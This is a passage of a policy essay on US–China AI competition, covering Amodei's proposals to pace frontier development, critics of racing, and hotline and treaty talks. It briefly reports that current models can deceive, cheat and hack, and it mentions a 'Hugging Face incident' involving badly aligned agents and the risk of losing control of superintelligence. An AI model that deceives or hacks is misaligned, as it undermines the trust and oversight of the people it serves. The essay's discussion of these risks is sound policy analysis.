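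The American government can also stop a model. In June 2026, government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government needs more moderate options. A government that can only do nothing or shut down a major product will probably wait too long to act.

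The United States seems more likely to hear about a problem in time, and China may be better able to act on it. I don't expect either advantage to be large enough to settle whether to race, because neither government has had to stop a project it believed was about to win.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The idea became mainstream in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's posts. He argued for pacing because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about that summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do.

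Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could put extra time to good use. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
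2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The second would address the competition between American companies that a lead over China leaves untouched.

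*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. But Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety.

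These aims are compatible if China also slows down or if chip controls hold it back, because American companies can then take their time. Otherwise, after a few months the companies will have to choose between safety and keeping the lead, and Amodei gives reasons for both choices in his essays.

Beijing may see the offer as asking it to stay in second place. In Katzke and Futerman's game, both states value mutual restraint at 10. If China valued it at only 3, because the deal left it permanently behind, it would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that the United States was doing the same, instead of 11%. Amodei could reply that export controls slow China down whether or not it agrees to a deal, and that giving them up would remove the main safeguard if talks failed.

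### Critics of pacing

White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed Amodei's call, but that policymakers' reactions were mixed. The Trump administration has resisted regulation for fear of losing ground to competitors. In July, Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) criticises this remark as needlessly hostile.

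Critics on the other side object that Amodei is still racing. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, believes that even a slower race would end in disaster. MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty from November 2025 states that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superintelligence with present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares would use military force to enforce a ban if necessary, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous, however, because both countries have nuclear weapons and Iran had none.

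Tegmark would let countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable AI for specific goals, such as driving cars or developing drugs. Companies could build AGI only after showing that it was safe, much as jet engine makers must show a very low failure rate. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines, and could then press other countries to follow.

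This plan requires less trust than a treaty, but it depends on a clear distinction between tools and AGI. That distinction was easier to imagine in 2024. Companies now sell general-purpose agents as tools, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be doing a specific task.

### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have agreed on little that would slow its development. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both steps. Axios reported that the two countries would also hold a regular dialogue on AI.

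Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

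A hotline could prevent a rogue AI's attack from being mistaken for an act of war. It can't do much to prevent the attack itself, and it works only if each government learns about its own companies' accidents and is willing to admit them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't sign a treaty limiting their long-range missiles until nine years later.

A treaty on superintelligence could also be difficult to carry out in China. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that one proposed treaty relies on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work. Foreign inspectors would struggle, as the Party's own leaders do, to find out what officials don't want to report.

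Sharing safety research would be easier. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because better methods of controlling AI, unlike locks on missiles, could also help a government repress its people by making a dictator's AI more obedient. Democracies would have to decide whether to accept that risk to make loss of control less likely everywhere.
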